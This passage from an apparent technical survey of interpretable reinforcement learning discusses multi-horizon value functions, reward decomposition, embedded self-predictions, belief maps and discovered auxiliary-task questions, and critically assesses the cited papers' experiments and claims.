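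Two papers from 2025, one by Masset and colleagues and one by Sousa and colleagues, add to this evidence. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) cites both for the finding that different dopamine neurons and striatal circuits represent value at different discounts. Masset is an author of the 2026 paper too. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work by Sousa and colleagues for the claim that dopamine neurons also reflect the distribution of future rewards when a cue appears.

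A decoder needs values at a range of discounts to recover timing, but having them doesn't guarantee a precise result. Neurons are noisy, and the three-step example shows that a little noise can move a reward to the wrong step. An experimenter can reduce the noise by averaging many trials, but the animal has to act on the current trial alone. Even an accurate decoder wouldn't show that the animal uses the timing to choose.

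### Agents with many horizons

Before these recordings, *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) modeled an agent as many "micro-agents", each with its own discount and value estimate. The combined agent discounted hyperbolically, weighting a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+ct)$ for some positive constant $c$. People and animals often do the same. For example, someone might take \$1 million today over \$1.1 million tomorrow but prefer \$1.1 million in 366 days to \$1 million in 365, a reversal that no single exponential discount can produce.

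Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, brought the idea to deep networks. With $c = 1$, the hyperbolic weight is a plain average of exponential ones:

$$\frac{1}{1+t} = \int_0^1 \gamma^t\,d\gamma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q^{\text{hyp}}(s,a) = \int_0^1 Q^{\gamma}(s,a)\,d\gamma$$

The agent learns action values at several discounts from one shared network and replaces the integral with a weighted sum. This sum is stable because its weights are positive and add up to no more than 1, so an error in one value has a smaller effect on the total. The same predictions can therefore be accurate enough to choose actions under a new discount but too rough to recover when an outcome is expected.

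The hyperbolic agent outperformed Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained an agent that learned the values at every discount but used only one discount to choose its actions, and it did nearly as well. Most of the gain came from the extra predictions improving the shared network. The second agent's values at the other discounts don't directly affect its actions, so they can't explain why it chose a move.

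Romoff and colleagues, who worked at the same time, learn the differences between values at neighboring discounts:

$$W_z = V_{\gamma_z} - V_{\gamma_{z-1}}, \qquad W_z(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\gamma_z - \gamma_{z-1})\,V_{\gamma_{z-1}}(s') + \gamma_z W_z(s')\right]$$

Adding all the differences to the value at the smallest discount gives the ordinary value. Each difference also roughly indicates when reward is expected, because it weights a reward $k$ steps after the next one by $\gamma_z^k - \gamma_{z-1}^k$. For discounts of 0.98 and 0.99, this weight is zero for an immediate reward, peaks at about 69 steps and is at least half its peak from about 16 to 190 steps. The differences cover wide, overlapping ranges of time, but reading them requires no inversion.

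Romoff and colleagues plotted the components during one episode in each of two Atari games. The component for the longest horizon started to fall well before the agent lost a life, while those for short horizons followed immediate events. The researchers suggest that such plots could show how long an agent must follow its policy before it reaches a region full of rewards. This is plausible, but two episodes only illustrate the idea. The agents were trained with PPO, so the components belonged to the critic, and a separate actor chose the moves.

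Across nine games, splitting the value improved the score in four or five and clearly lowered it in Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, the two games with the rarest rewards. Using longer horizons for the smallest component brought performance in those two games back to the ordinary agent's level.

Samiei and colleagues let an agent decide how much to rely on each horizon. The agent keeps tables of action values at ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, and a small network weights each discount factor according to the current state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted value. The weights appear to show directly how far ahead the agent is planning.

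They tested it on a grid, switching between three tasks. Total reward stayed between 36 and 40 points in all ten runs, close to the best agents with a fixed discount, but the weights varied more. On the last task, which combined a disappearing jackpot with small local rewards, fixed discounts with horizons of 64 and 128 steps worked best, with 32 slightly behind. In four runs, the weights settled on one of these. In five others, the weights were higher on discounts that did worse on their own, yet the agent still collected the jackpot every time. A reader could therefore infer a different horizon for the agent from each run, even though the main result was the same.

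Another example by Samiei and colleagues shows when values at several discounts fail to give a correct timetable of rewards. At a fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, so it is better only at middling discounts. If an agent learns the value of the best policy separately at discounts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the values are 10, 12.5 and 10. Solving for a three-step timetable gives roughly $(8.6, 15.6, -15.6)$, which matches neither branch. Recovering the timetable requires values that all describe the same policy. Samiei and colleagues' ten tables meet this condition because they all evaluate the policy the combined agent follows.

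### Learning each step separately

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, avoid the unstable inversion by varying the horizon instead of the discount. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected total of some outcome over the next $h$ steps, with $Q_0 = 0$. For every recorded step, the program moves each $Q_h$ toward a target built from the next shorter horizon:

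$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow Q_h(s,a) + \eta\left[\,o + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a') - Q_h(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $o$ is the outcome just observed, and $a'$ is what the policy under study would do next. The expected outcome on step $h$ is then the difference between two neighboring totals:

$$m_{h-1} = \frac{Q_h - Q_{h-1}}{\gamma^{h-1}}$$

If the outcome is an event that either happens or doesn't, this is the probability that it happens on step $h$.

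If an event is certain to happen on the third step, the totals at $\gamma = 1$ are 0, 0 and 1. A 1% error in the last total changes the recovered probability for the third step from 1 to 1.01 and leaves the probabilities for the first two steps at 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the formula would divide the thirtieth difference by 0.047, which would magnify its error about 21 times. Ruggeri and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ for their explanations.

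Their claim that off-policy data rule out learning the step-by-step outcomes directly seems too strong. The expected outcome on step $h$ is the average, over next states, of the expected outcome on step $h-1$ from each of those states. A program can learn these expected outcomes from single steps of any behavior that tries all the actions, without computing totals.

In the test, a taxi on a small grid has to fetch a passenger before its fuel runs out. On each move, the taxi uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. It earns 10 points for a pickup and 20 for a drop-off, and loses 1 per move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. The program predicted six events (drop-off, pickup, refueling, failure, traffic and moving) for each of the next 30 steps.

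With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was most likely to pick up the passenger on steps 4 and 5 and drop them off on steps 9 and 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick up the passenger from about step 18 onward. A person can see from these timings that the plan changes between 9 and 10 units, but could not see this from a single value per state.

The method can also compare the chosen action with an alternative. In another state, the policy sent the taxi south, which made a quick pickup and drop-off likely but gave it a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel on step 6. If the taxi had gone east, it would have refueled first. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that designers could use such comparisons to adjust the reward, for example by changing the penalty for failure.

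These are still separate probabilities for each step. At 10 units of fuel, the forecast includes some chance of refueling, because the taxi turns back if it meets traffic early. The probabilities alone don't show that refueling and a quick drop-off happen in different possible futures.

To measure accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities from the game's rules and compared them with the predictions in states from 10,000 episodes. The table gives errors in probability, averaged over ten runs, with the typical error taken as the square root of the mean squared error:

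| Event | Typical error, chosen action | Largest error, chosen action | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refueling | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Failure | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.022 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy. The typical errors are small, which supports this, but they are small partly because rare events have a probability near zero on most steps, which is easy to predict. The largest errors matter more to someone asking about one particular decision. For most events, these errors are worse for the actions the taxi didn't take, and comparing actions requires those predictions. The predictions also tend to be too low, because every total starts at zero and the prediction for each horizon carries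 over the shortfall from shorter ones. The published plots label the missing probability "terminated/unknown".

Predicting six events at each of 30 steps takes 180 predictions for every state and action, and the program trained them for 5 million steps, ten times as long as the policy. The predictions don't cover anything after step 30. With the policy's discount factor of 0.99, rewards after that point could add up to 74 times the largest single reward, though much less when episodes end soon.

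Nobody tested whether the plots help people predict what the taxi will do. The taxi chooses actions using its own table of action values, and the event predictions are trained separately, so the plots don't affect its choices. A reader can still check the predictions against the action values. The six events and the end of the episode cover everything that can happen, and each has a fixed reward. If the episode is almost sure to end within 30 steps, multiplying the probabilities by the rewards and discounting at 0.99 should nearly reproduce the taxi's value for an action. A large gap would then mean that either the explanation or the value is wrong.

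## Agents that choose actions through human-named predictions

The taxi would have made the same moves without the forecasts of its pickups and drop-offs, so they don't explain those moves. Suppose a delivery robot's values depend only on travel time, and it takes a valley road because that is faster than the hill road. A screen correctly forecasts that the valley road uses 4 liters of fuel and the hill road 6. A viewer might think the robot chose the valley road to save fuel, but it would have taken that road even if it used 10 liters.

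An agent uses a prediction if it computes its action values from that prediction. Designers can build an agent that does this by naming a set of predictions and then making the agent choose actions using values computed from them.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

The simplest arrangement splits the reward. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, had agents learn a separate action value $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$ and choose the action with the highest sum:

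$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

This is the successor-feature formula with the weights already multiplied in, so every component is in units of reward. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, one can plot the differences between the two actions' components as a bar chart.

The reliability of the bars depends on how the components are trained. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each component as though the agent will always do what is best for that type of reward. In Cliffworld, a small grid with a treasure worth 15 and gold worth 10, the HRA agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then pushed against the wall until the episode ended. Going up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. For any other move, the treasure component still included the 15 for the treasure, and the gold component included the 10 for the gold.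 Ignoring discounting, going up was therefore worth 15 and pushing against the wall about 25, so the agent chose the wall at every step. The predictions determined its moves but were wrong about what it would do, because it went on to collect neither reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component with the next action that is best overall:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \eta\left[r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\right], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

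In the table-based case, each component provably converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. In Cliffworld, where the exact values could be calculated, the errors of a neural-network version shrank almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

They also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Its reward includes penalties for crashing and using fuel, a bonus for landing, and several shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning (for example, rewards for moving slowly or being close to the pad). The bars showed that shaping rewards governed almost every decision, even near the ground, where the crash penalty should have mattered most. Because the spacecraft landed safely, its behavior alone did not reveal this.

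Named components also allow simple checks. The HRA agent had large positive values for the velocity penalty, which had to be wrong because a penalty can only subtract. A single total could easily have hidden this error. The researchers traced it to their optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

### Predictions inside the value function

Splitting the reward doesn't help in a game whose only reward is a win or a loss at the end. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let the designer name any features, whether or not the reward mentions them. In their embedded self-prediction model, one network predicts $Q_F(s,a)$, the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ and from then on always takes its own highest-valued action. A combining network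 $C$ turns these predictions into an action value:

$$Q(s,a) = C\left(Q_F(s,a)\right)$$

Anything that influences the choice therefore has to pass through a named prediction. (If $C$ is linear, this is $\psi^\top w$ again.)

Each learning step makes two updates. Let $a'$ be the highest-valued action in the next state, and let $\beta$ be the discount factor for reward. The program moves the predictions and the value towards these targets, which it computes with older copies of the networks:

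$$Q_F(s,a) \to F(s,a) + \gamma\,Q_F(s',a'), \qquad C\left(Q_F(s,a)\right) \to r + \beta\,Q(s',a')$$

The value update changes only the combining network and treats the predictions as fixed inputs, so an error in predicted reward can't change what the "fuel used" output predicts. Chua and colleagues' method trains successor features only through the value, so such an error can change what those features predict.

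The predictions and the policy depend on each other. Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version still converges to the optimal policy, with predictions arbitrarily close to correct. The proof requires that the program refresh its targets rarely enough and that the features be rich enough that, roughly, two situations with the same predicted totals always have the same value. It doesn't cover neural networks.

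They suggest choosing features that describe how an episode can end and what happens before then. If a variable has a few meaningful ranges, such as safe and unsafe pole angles, the feature marks the current range, and its total shows how long the agent stays in that range. For other variables, the feature is the variable's change at each step.

### Sound explanations

Suppose the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$. An explanation in Lin and colleagues' sense lists the difference $\Delta_i$ between the two predictions of each feature, together with a weight $W_i$. It is sound if the products add up to the whole preference:

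$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i W_i\,\Delta_i$$

If the combining network is linear, its own weights satisfy the equation. The equation alone is a weak requirement, though, because different weights can satisfy it. For example, if two features differ by 2 and −0.5 and the preference is 0.5, the weights $(0.25, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(0.75, 2)$ are all sound.

Lin and colleagues choose among such weights with integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers developed for explaining image classifiers and similar networks. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for $b$, written $X_b$, to those for $a$, written $X_a$, and averages the slope of $C$ along the way:

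$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\left(X_b + \alpha\,(X_a - X_b)\right)d\alpha$$

The resulting weights are always sound, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. (The program approximates the integral with 30 steps.)

Suppose an agent keeps its coins only if it gets out of a cave. The features are the coins it picks up and its chance of getting out, and the combining network has learned to multiply them. The deep tunnel offers 3 coins and a 0.5 chance, so it is worth 1.5. The shallow tunnel offers 1 coin and a chance of 1, so it is worth 1. Along the straight line between these two pairs of feature values, the chance averages 0.75 and the coins average 2. The deep tunnel's two extra coins therefore contribute $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$ to the difference in value, and its lower chance contributes $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$.

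The straight line is a convention, and other paths give other answers:

| Path from the shallow tunnel to the deep one | Coins | Chance of getting out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Change the coins first | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Change the chance first | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rows are valid, so the length of a bar depends partly on the method. The line also passes through combinations, such as 2 coins with a 0.75 chance, that may not match any real action. The combining network may never have trained on similar combinations, but its slopes there still contribute to the bar lengths.

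When an agent has dozens of features, a minimal sufficient explanation shortens the account of its choice to the smallest set of favorable contributions that outweighs all the unfavorable ones. Suppose the contributions to a robot's choice of route are +3 for time, +2 for battery, +1 for a smooth ride, −3.5 for collision risk and −0.5 for noise. The unfavorable contributions total −4. Time alone doesn't outweigh them, but time and battery together add up to +5, so the explanation consists of those two.

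Juozapaitis and colleagues, who used the idea for split rewards, add the smallest set of drawbacks that makes every named advantage necessary. Without battery, the remaining advantage would be 3, and collision risk alone exceeds that, so the explanation also names collision risk, which reduces the five bars to three. But the result depends on how the designer divided the features. If battery were two features of +1 each, the explanation would need three advantages, and the smooth ride could replace either half of the battery.

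### Three case studies

Lin and colleagues compared the model with standard DQN agents in Lunar Lander, CartPole and Tug of War, training each agent ten times. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Tug of War is a strategy game the researchers built in StarCraft II, in which two players buy units for two lanes and try to destroy each other's bases.

In Lunar Lander and CartPole, the new agents' final scores were statistically indistinguishable from DQN's. In Tug of War, the new agents did at least as well as DQN, and the version with 17 features won almost every game against the opponent it had trained on. A DQN agent with the same 17-number bottleneck, but without training to predict the features, consistently failed to learn the game, so learning to predict the named features seems to have helped there.

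The researchers checked the predictions by running each policy many times from a set of test states and comparing the outcomes with the predicted values. The errors were small by the end of training. However, the test states came from running the same policy, so the small errors are weak evidence of accuracy in unusual situations, where two of the clearest flaws appeared.

In CartPole, the agent correctly pushed left when the cart was close to the right edge, mainly because of its predictions about that edge. In the mirror-image state, near the left edge, it wrongly pushed left again, and the explanation was based on the angle of the pole instead of the edge. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent had not learned how much the left edge matters, presumably because it had rarely been near it.

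In a Tug of War game against a new opponent, a large force attacked the agent's bottom lane. The agent had enough money to defend the lane but bought a single building and lost. The explanation showed that the agent expected a larger purchase to protect the lane, but gave more weight to the damage its units might later do in the top lane. Its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

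Anyone watching could see that these moves were mistakes. The explanations added a likely cause and a remedy: more training near the left edge and against more varied opponents. Retraining the agents this way and checking whether the mistakes disappeared would test the diagnoses.

### Sound but misleading

An explanation can be sound, meaning that it correctly connects the agent's choice to its predictions, even when those predictions are wrong. A Tug of War agent with 131 features predicted negative numbers of surviving units, and explanations built on those predictions would still be sound. Each bar in an explanation is the difference between the predictions for two actions, multiplied by a weight. In the mirrored CartPole state, a short bar for the left edge could mean that the agent predicted the same risk of crossing it for both moves, or that the combining network gave the risk too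 little weight. A reader needs to see both the differences and the weights to know which to correct.

The combining network can also use a prediction for something its name doesn't suggest. If slow routes also burn more fuel, a network trained only on arrival times may rely partly on the fuel prediction, much as regression gave the bell half the credit for the coin. The fuel bar then describes the agent correctly, but it doesn't show what the designers reward. Every feature in Tug of War can be misread this way, because the only reward is for winning.

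Even a sound explanation can be hard to interpret. In one Lunar Lander state, the explanation's bar for landing favored doing nothing over the action the agent preferred. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may be arbitrary, or that landing sooner gives the craft less time to earn reward by moving to the center of the pad, but they can't tell which from the numbers.

They respond at most length to the objection that people have to supply the features. They argue that the effort is often reasonable, because many applications already have meaningful variables or experts who can name some. Without such features, an explanation can only highlight parts of the raw input, and viewers have to guess what the highlights mean. This is a good defense for simulators and engineered systems, but it doesn't help with an effect nobody thought to name, such as the vase broken on the left branch.

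### Explaining by expected states

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) lists the states an agent expects to visit, so no one has to choose features. While a Q-learning agent learns its values, a second table, the belief map, learns a successor representation from the same steps. Each update to the map assumes the same next action as the value update does. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and summing gives exactly $Q$ after every update. When a value is wrong, the map therefore contains the mistaken expectations that led to it.

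A blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of recorded play stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map gave a higher chance of going over 21 than a well-trained agent's map did. The map revealed the expectation behind the early stopping, which watching the agent play would not.

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can recover such explanations after training, because equally good routes can have the same value, as the two doors worth 3 did. Their proof rules out methods that use only the values. Someone who can also run the finished policy can see which door it takes, but the mixture of past experience that produced the values may still be lost.

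The agent doesn't use the belief map to choose actions, so in that sense the map is a displayed prediction. But in the tabular case it agrees exactly with $Q$, which the agent does use. Neural networks start from random weights, so this agreement is no longer guaranteed, and Yau and colleagues warn that people could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The map also grows quickly. For CartPole, they divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 states. For larger problems, they suggest predicting human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, which would bring back named features.

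The term "intended outcomes" is too broad for the states on a belief map, because the map shows outcomes the agent intends and side effects it only foresees in the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter test: an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action at least as good. At the junction, with weights $(1, -1)$ on coins and hazards, going left brings 3 coins and 1 hazard, worth 2, and going right brings 2 coins and 0.5 hazards, worth 1.5. If going right also guaranteed 3 coins, it would be worth 2.5, more than going left, so the agent intends the coins. If going right instead guaranteed 1 hazard, it would be worth only 1, so the agent foresees the hazard without intending it.

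### What people made of the explanations

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. Their agent chose which of four objects to attack in a simple strategy game by adding up its predictions for six reward components. Some participants saw these predictions as bars, some saw saliency maps (pictures of which parts of the input affected each component), some saw both and some saw neither.

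After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked. Only the group that saw both the bars and the saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars scored higher than those who had not ($p = 0.012$), and the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker ($p = 0.086$).

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. This was odd because the agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced the predictions to the learning rule, SARSA, which evaluates the policy the agent follows while it explores, including its random attacks. Juozapaitis and colleagues reject SARSA for explanations because the components it learns describe a policy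 that the finished agent no longer follows.

Participants also had to predict each decision before they saw it, and the explanations did not consistently help them do so. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both kinds of explanation were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and some of its members complained of confusion.

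Saulières describes a 2023 method that combines reward decomposition with a two-level policy to explain both single actions and the overall policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes two user studies that compare explaining an agent by reward decomposition, by showing what would have happened after a different action, and by both together.

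Participants in Anderson and colleagues' study struggled with six reward types, and Lin and colleagues' largest agent has 131 features. Minimal sufficient explanations are meant to make that many features manageable, but Lin and colleagues left testing whether the explanations help people spot an agent's flaws for future work.

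## Predictions whose questions the agent learns for itself

An agent that chooses actions using named predictions can't forecast an effect that nobody listed, such as a broken vase. Designers who want agents for dozens of games also have to write a new list for each game. A learning program can pick the cumulants instead. It might find effects that no person thought of, but those effects won't come with names.

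Researchers built such programs to improve learning, not to explain the agent. A deep agent turns each screen into an internal representation, a vector of numbers from which it computes its policy. If the agent must also answer extra questions about the future from the same vector, known as auxiliary tasks, training pushes the vector to keep the information those answers depend on. Two common hand-made tasks are reward prediction, in which the agent predicts the next reward, and pixel control, in which it predicts how much it could change the brightness of each part of the screen. Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* that some questions suit a task better than others, and that it may be hard to tell in advance which ones do.

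### How the questions change

The agent has two networks. The answer network, with parameters $\theta$, turns recent observations into the representation $x$. The policy, the value estimate and the answers to all the questions are linear functions of $x$. The question network, with parameters $\eta$, takes the next few observations and outputs a cumulant and a discount factor for each question. It can use future observations because only training needs the cumulants, so the program can wait a few steps before computing them. Every question is about what happens under the agent's current policy.

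Training alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, the agent makes several updates to $\theta$ while the question network stays fixed. An outer step then changes the questions:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \alpha'\,\nabla_\theta\left[L^{\text{RL}}(\theta_{k-1}) + L^{\text{ans}}(\theta_{k-1})\right], \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - \alpha\,\nabla_\eta \sum_k L^{\text{RL}}(\theta_k)$$

$L^{\text{RL}}$ is the agent's loss on its main task, and $L^{\text{ans}}$ is the error in its answers. The main loss depends on $\eta$ only through $\theta$, because different questions would have produced different values of $\theta$. The outer gradient (the meta-gradient) measures this effect by applying the chain rule back through all the inner updates.

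Suppose $\theta$ is a single number that measures how strongly the representation reflects whether a door is open. The target for $\theta$ is 1 in the task, with task loss $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$, but only $\eta = 0.2$ in the current question, with answer loss $\tfrac12(\eta-\theta)^2$. If the answer loss alone trains $\theta$, one inner step from 0 with $\alpha' = 0.5$ gives $\theta = 0.1$. Raising $\eta$ slightly would have raised $\theta$ by half as much, so the slope of the task loss with respect to $\eta$ is $-0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.45$. An outer step with $\alpha = 1$ therefore moves $\eta$ to 0.65. The next inner step raises $\theta$ to 0.375, compared with 0.15 under the old question.

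### What the discovered questions achieved

In the stricter of two sets of experiments, only the answer loss trained the representation, and the task's own loss trained only the policy and value that used it. Two of the tests took place in small worlds called Puddleworld and Collect-objects. In Puddleworld, the agent moves around a square with continuous positions. In Collect-objects, it has 40 steps to pick up two objects in four rooms, earning 1 for the first and 2 for the second if it takes them in the right order. The discovered questions led to optimal policies in both worlds, while reward prediction and a question network frozen at its random starting values led to notably worse ones.

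On Atari games, the agent's policies were comparable to those of IMPALA, a strong actor-critic agent that trained its representation directly on the task. Agents that used reward prediction or pixel control instead learned almost nothing. In two of the six games, Gravitar and Frostbite, the agent with discovered questions did significantly better than IMPALA. However, training directly on the task was faster, and each result averages only three runs.

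The method needs a fairly long inner loop. With one or two inner updates in Collect-objects, the final policy did nothing meaningful, because such a short loop ends before the benefit of a good question appears. Of the lengths tested, 25 updates worked best and 50 was somewhat worse. Two questions were too few for a good representation, and 128 questions slowed learning.

The other experiments trained the representation on the task and the questions together, across 57 Atari games. Veeriah and colleagues looked closely at the ten games where pixel control had helped most, a choice that favors pixel control. Their agent did much better than IMPALA in six of these games, slightly better in two and worse in two.

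These results are good evidence that the questions were useful. They don't show what any question was about, because Veeriah and colleagues compared scores and settings and did not analyze the content of the cumulants.

Seven years later, *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* applied the same method to shares in four markets. Over a 15-month test on Dow Jones companies, the agent with discovered questions returned 21.8% a year, compared with 15.7% for the same kind of agent without them. Results were best with 16 to 64 questions. The paper attributes the gains partly to better detection of market changes, but its evidence consists of returns and trading patterns, and nobody checked whether any of the questions responded to such changes.

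### Why the questions have no names

The question network defines a discovered question, so anyone with that network can still check the agent's prediction by running the network on recorded experience, adding up the discounted cumulants and comparing the total with the agent's answer. But the cumulant is the output of a neural network, and the outer gradient does not train it to match a human category. In the door example, the question changed only because of its effect on the task loss.

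Many sets of questions also have the same effect, just as many mixtures of features give the same values. Suppose all the questions share a discount factor. Let $G$ be the vector of observed totals, and let $Wx$ be the answers. If we rotate the cumulants with a matrix $R$ and start the answer weights at $RW$, the answer loss is

$$\tfrac12\left\|RG - RWx\right\|^2 = \tfrac12\left\|G - Wx\right\|^2$$

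The two losses agree for every $x$, so they change the representation in the same way. With plain gradient descent, an agent with the rotated questions would therefore play identically throughout. In the actual method, separate discounts and a limit on the size of each cumulant rule out most exact rotations. But reversing a cumulant's sign or swapping two questions still makes no difference to what the agent learns.

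Even the discount factor can mislead a reader about the time span of a prediction. Suppose the question network outputs the cumulant $\Phi(o_{t+1}) - \gamma\,\Phi(o_{t+2})$, where $\Phi$ is any measurement of a screen. The discounted total is just $\Phi(o_{t+1})$, because the later terms cancel, as they do in potential-based reward shaping. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reader would take the answer for a forecast over about a hundred steps, but it describes only the next screen.

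The definition also changes during training. Veeriah and colleagues note that the cumulants depend on future observations, so a change of policy affects them even if the question network stays the same. In the joint experiments, the question network took the agent's representation as input, so an update to the representation could change the question. A label that fitted halfway through training might therefore be wrong by the end.

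### Random questions also help

*Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a question's meaning must relate to the task for the question to be useful. It used random questions and did not improve them by gradient descent.

For Atari, Zheng and colleagues divided the screen into 16 patches and computed a random weighted sum of the pixels in each. The features were the changes in these sums from one step to the next. A generator then built questions by randomly linking features and other predictions, with a fixed action at each link. A typical question is how much certain patches will change if the agent presses a particular sequence of buttons and then follows its policy. The generator produces 528 questions for a game with four actions. One of the paper's examples adds the next value of one feature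 to the discounted total of another, and the researchers concede that its meaning is hard to describe.

In these experiments, as in the stricter tests of 2019, only the predictions trained the representation. Across 49 Atari games, the resulting agents outperformed an actor-critic agent whose whole network was trained on the game's reward. On 12 three-dimensional tasks in DeepMind Lab, they matched the actor-critic agent's final performance.

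In a small experiment, by contrast, the question was easy to understand but didn't help the agent. The agent moved at random in a 7-by-7 room and had to learn the value of each square, with a reward at one square by the top wall. Its question was how often it would bump into a wall, as a discounted total. The answer is the same for mirror-image squares, so learning it didn't train the representation to distinguish the side with the reward from the side without it, and the learned values were symmetric and wrong. Questions built from 64 random features eventually did as well as a full set of questions about bumps after every sequence of up to four moves.

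In the 2019 experiments, however, random questions did worse than discovered ones. One difference between the papers is that Zheng and colleagues' questions specify sequences of actions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced these with plain discounted totals of random features, performance was worse in three of six games, about the same in two and better in one. The structure of the questions seems to matter, but it may not fully explain why the two papers' results differ.

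*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) used simpler random questions with a clearer theory. Each question is about a set of screens that no person selected. An untrained network assigns a number to every screen, and the set contains the screens above a threshold, which the program sets so that a chosen share is included. The answer is the set's successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to those screens if the agent acts completely at random.

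They trained a large network to answer 100 such questions from recorded play in 46 Atari games, without using the rewards. Then they froze the representation and learned action values as weighted sums of its outputs. After 3.75 million steps of play with rewards, the agent was competitive in many games with a DQN agent trained for 50 million steps.

Their theorem helps explain why replacing any one question has little effect on the representation. With $d$ features, the representation that best predicts the answers to questions about randomly drawn sets, on average, spans the top $d$ singular vectors of the successor measure. (In symmetric environments, these are the eigenvectors used as maps earlier.) The result depends on how the program draws the sets rather than on which ones it draws.

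Some kinds of random question work better than others. Farebrother and colleagues also selected screens with hash functions, which can give unrelated labels to two screens that differ by one pixel. Training on these questions worked better than no training but much worse than training on questions from random networks, which tend to treat similar screens alike. Useful questions may therefore need to treat similar states alike, which is a much weaker requirement than having a name.

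### Tying each question to an object

In *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023) tried to give learned questions some of the meaning they say is missing from earlier work, such as that of Veeriah and colleagues. Their question network begins with slot attention, which divides an image among a few vectors, called slots, and learns to rebuild the image from them. Each slot tends to capture one object. A further network, trained by the main task's loss, turns each slot into one cumulant. The rebuilding loss therefore determines which object a question concerns, and the main task determines what the agent predicts about that object.

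The agent has only five questions, and it feeds its predicted answers into the network that computes its action values. This resembles the embedded self-prediction model, but the network also receives other features of the image, so the agent can choose an action without relying on the predictions.

Ordinary double DQN, which has no such questions, did marginally better in a version of Collect-objects with fixed object positions. When the objects moved after every episode, the object-based agent learned much faster than the others. It also earned more reward in two video games, CoinRun and StarPilot, when the level changed after every episode.

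The evidence about what the predictions mean comes from Collect-objects. Nath and colleagues kept the red and blue goals in place, put the agent in each square in turn, and colored the square by the agent's prediction. The prediction from each goal's slot was higher near that goal. They suggest that the predictions reflected some form of distance to these objects.

This makes "about the red goal" a reasonable label in that grid, but the prediction could count arrivals at the goal or measure something that rises gradually as the agent gets closer. The pictures also show only one layout, so the prediction might just favor that corner of the map. If the experimenters moved the red goal and the bright area followed it, they could rule this out.

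Nath and colleagues warn that slot attention relies heavily on color, so objects of similar colors can end up in the same slot, and that small or constantly moving objects may not get a slot. When they compared different kinds of predictions as inputs to the action values, those hand-crafted by people who knew the task performed best.

### Learning rules that invent their own predictions

In all these agents, a prediction is still the expected total of some cumulant. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes an agent that also learns its update target. The target is the output of a neural network, which meta-gradients adjust while the agent learns.

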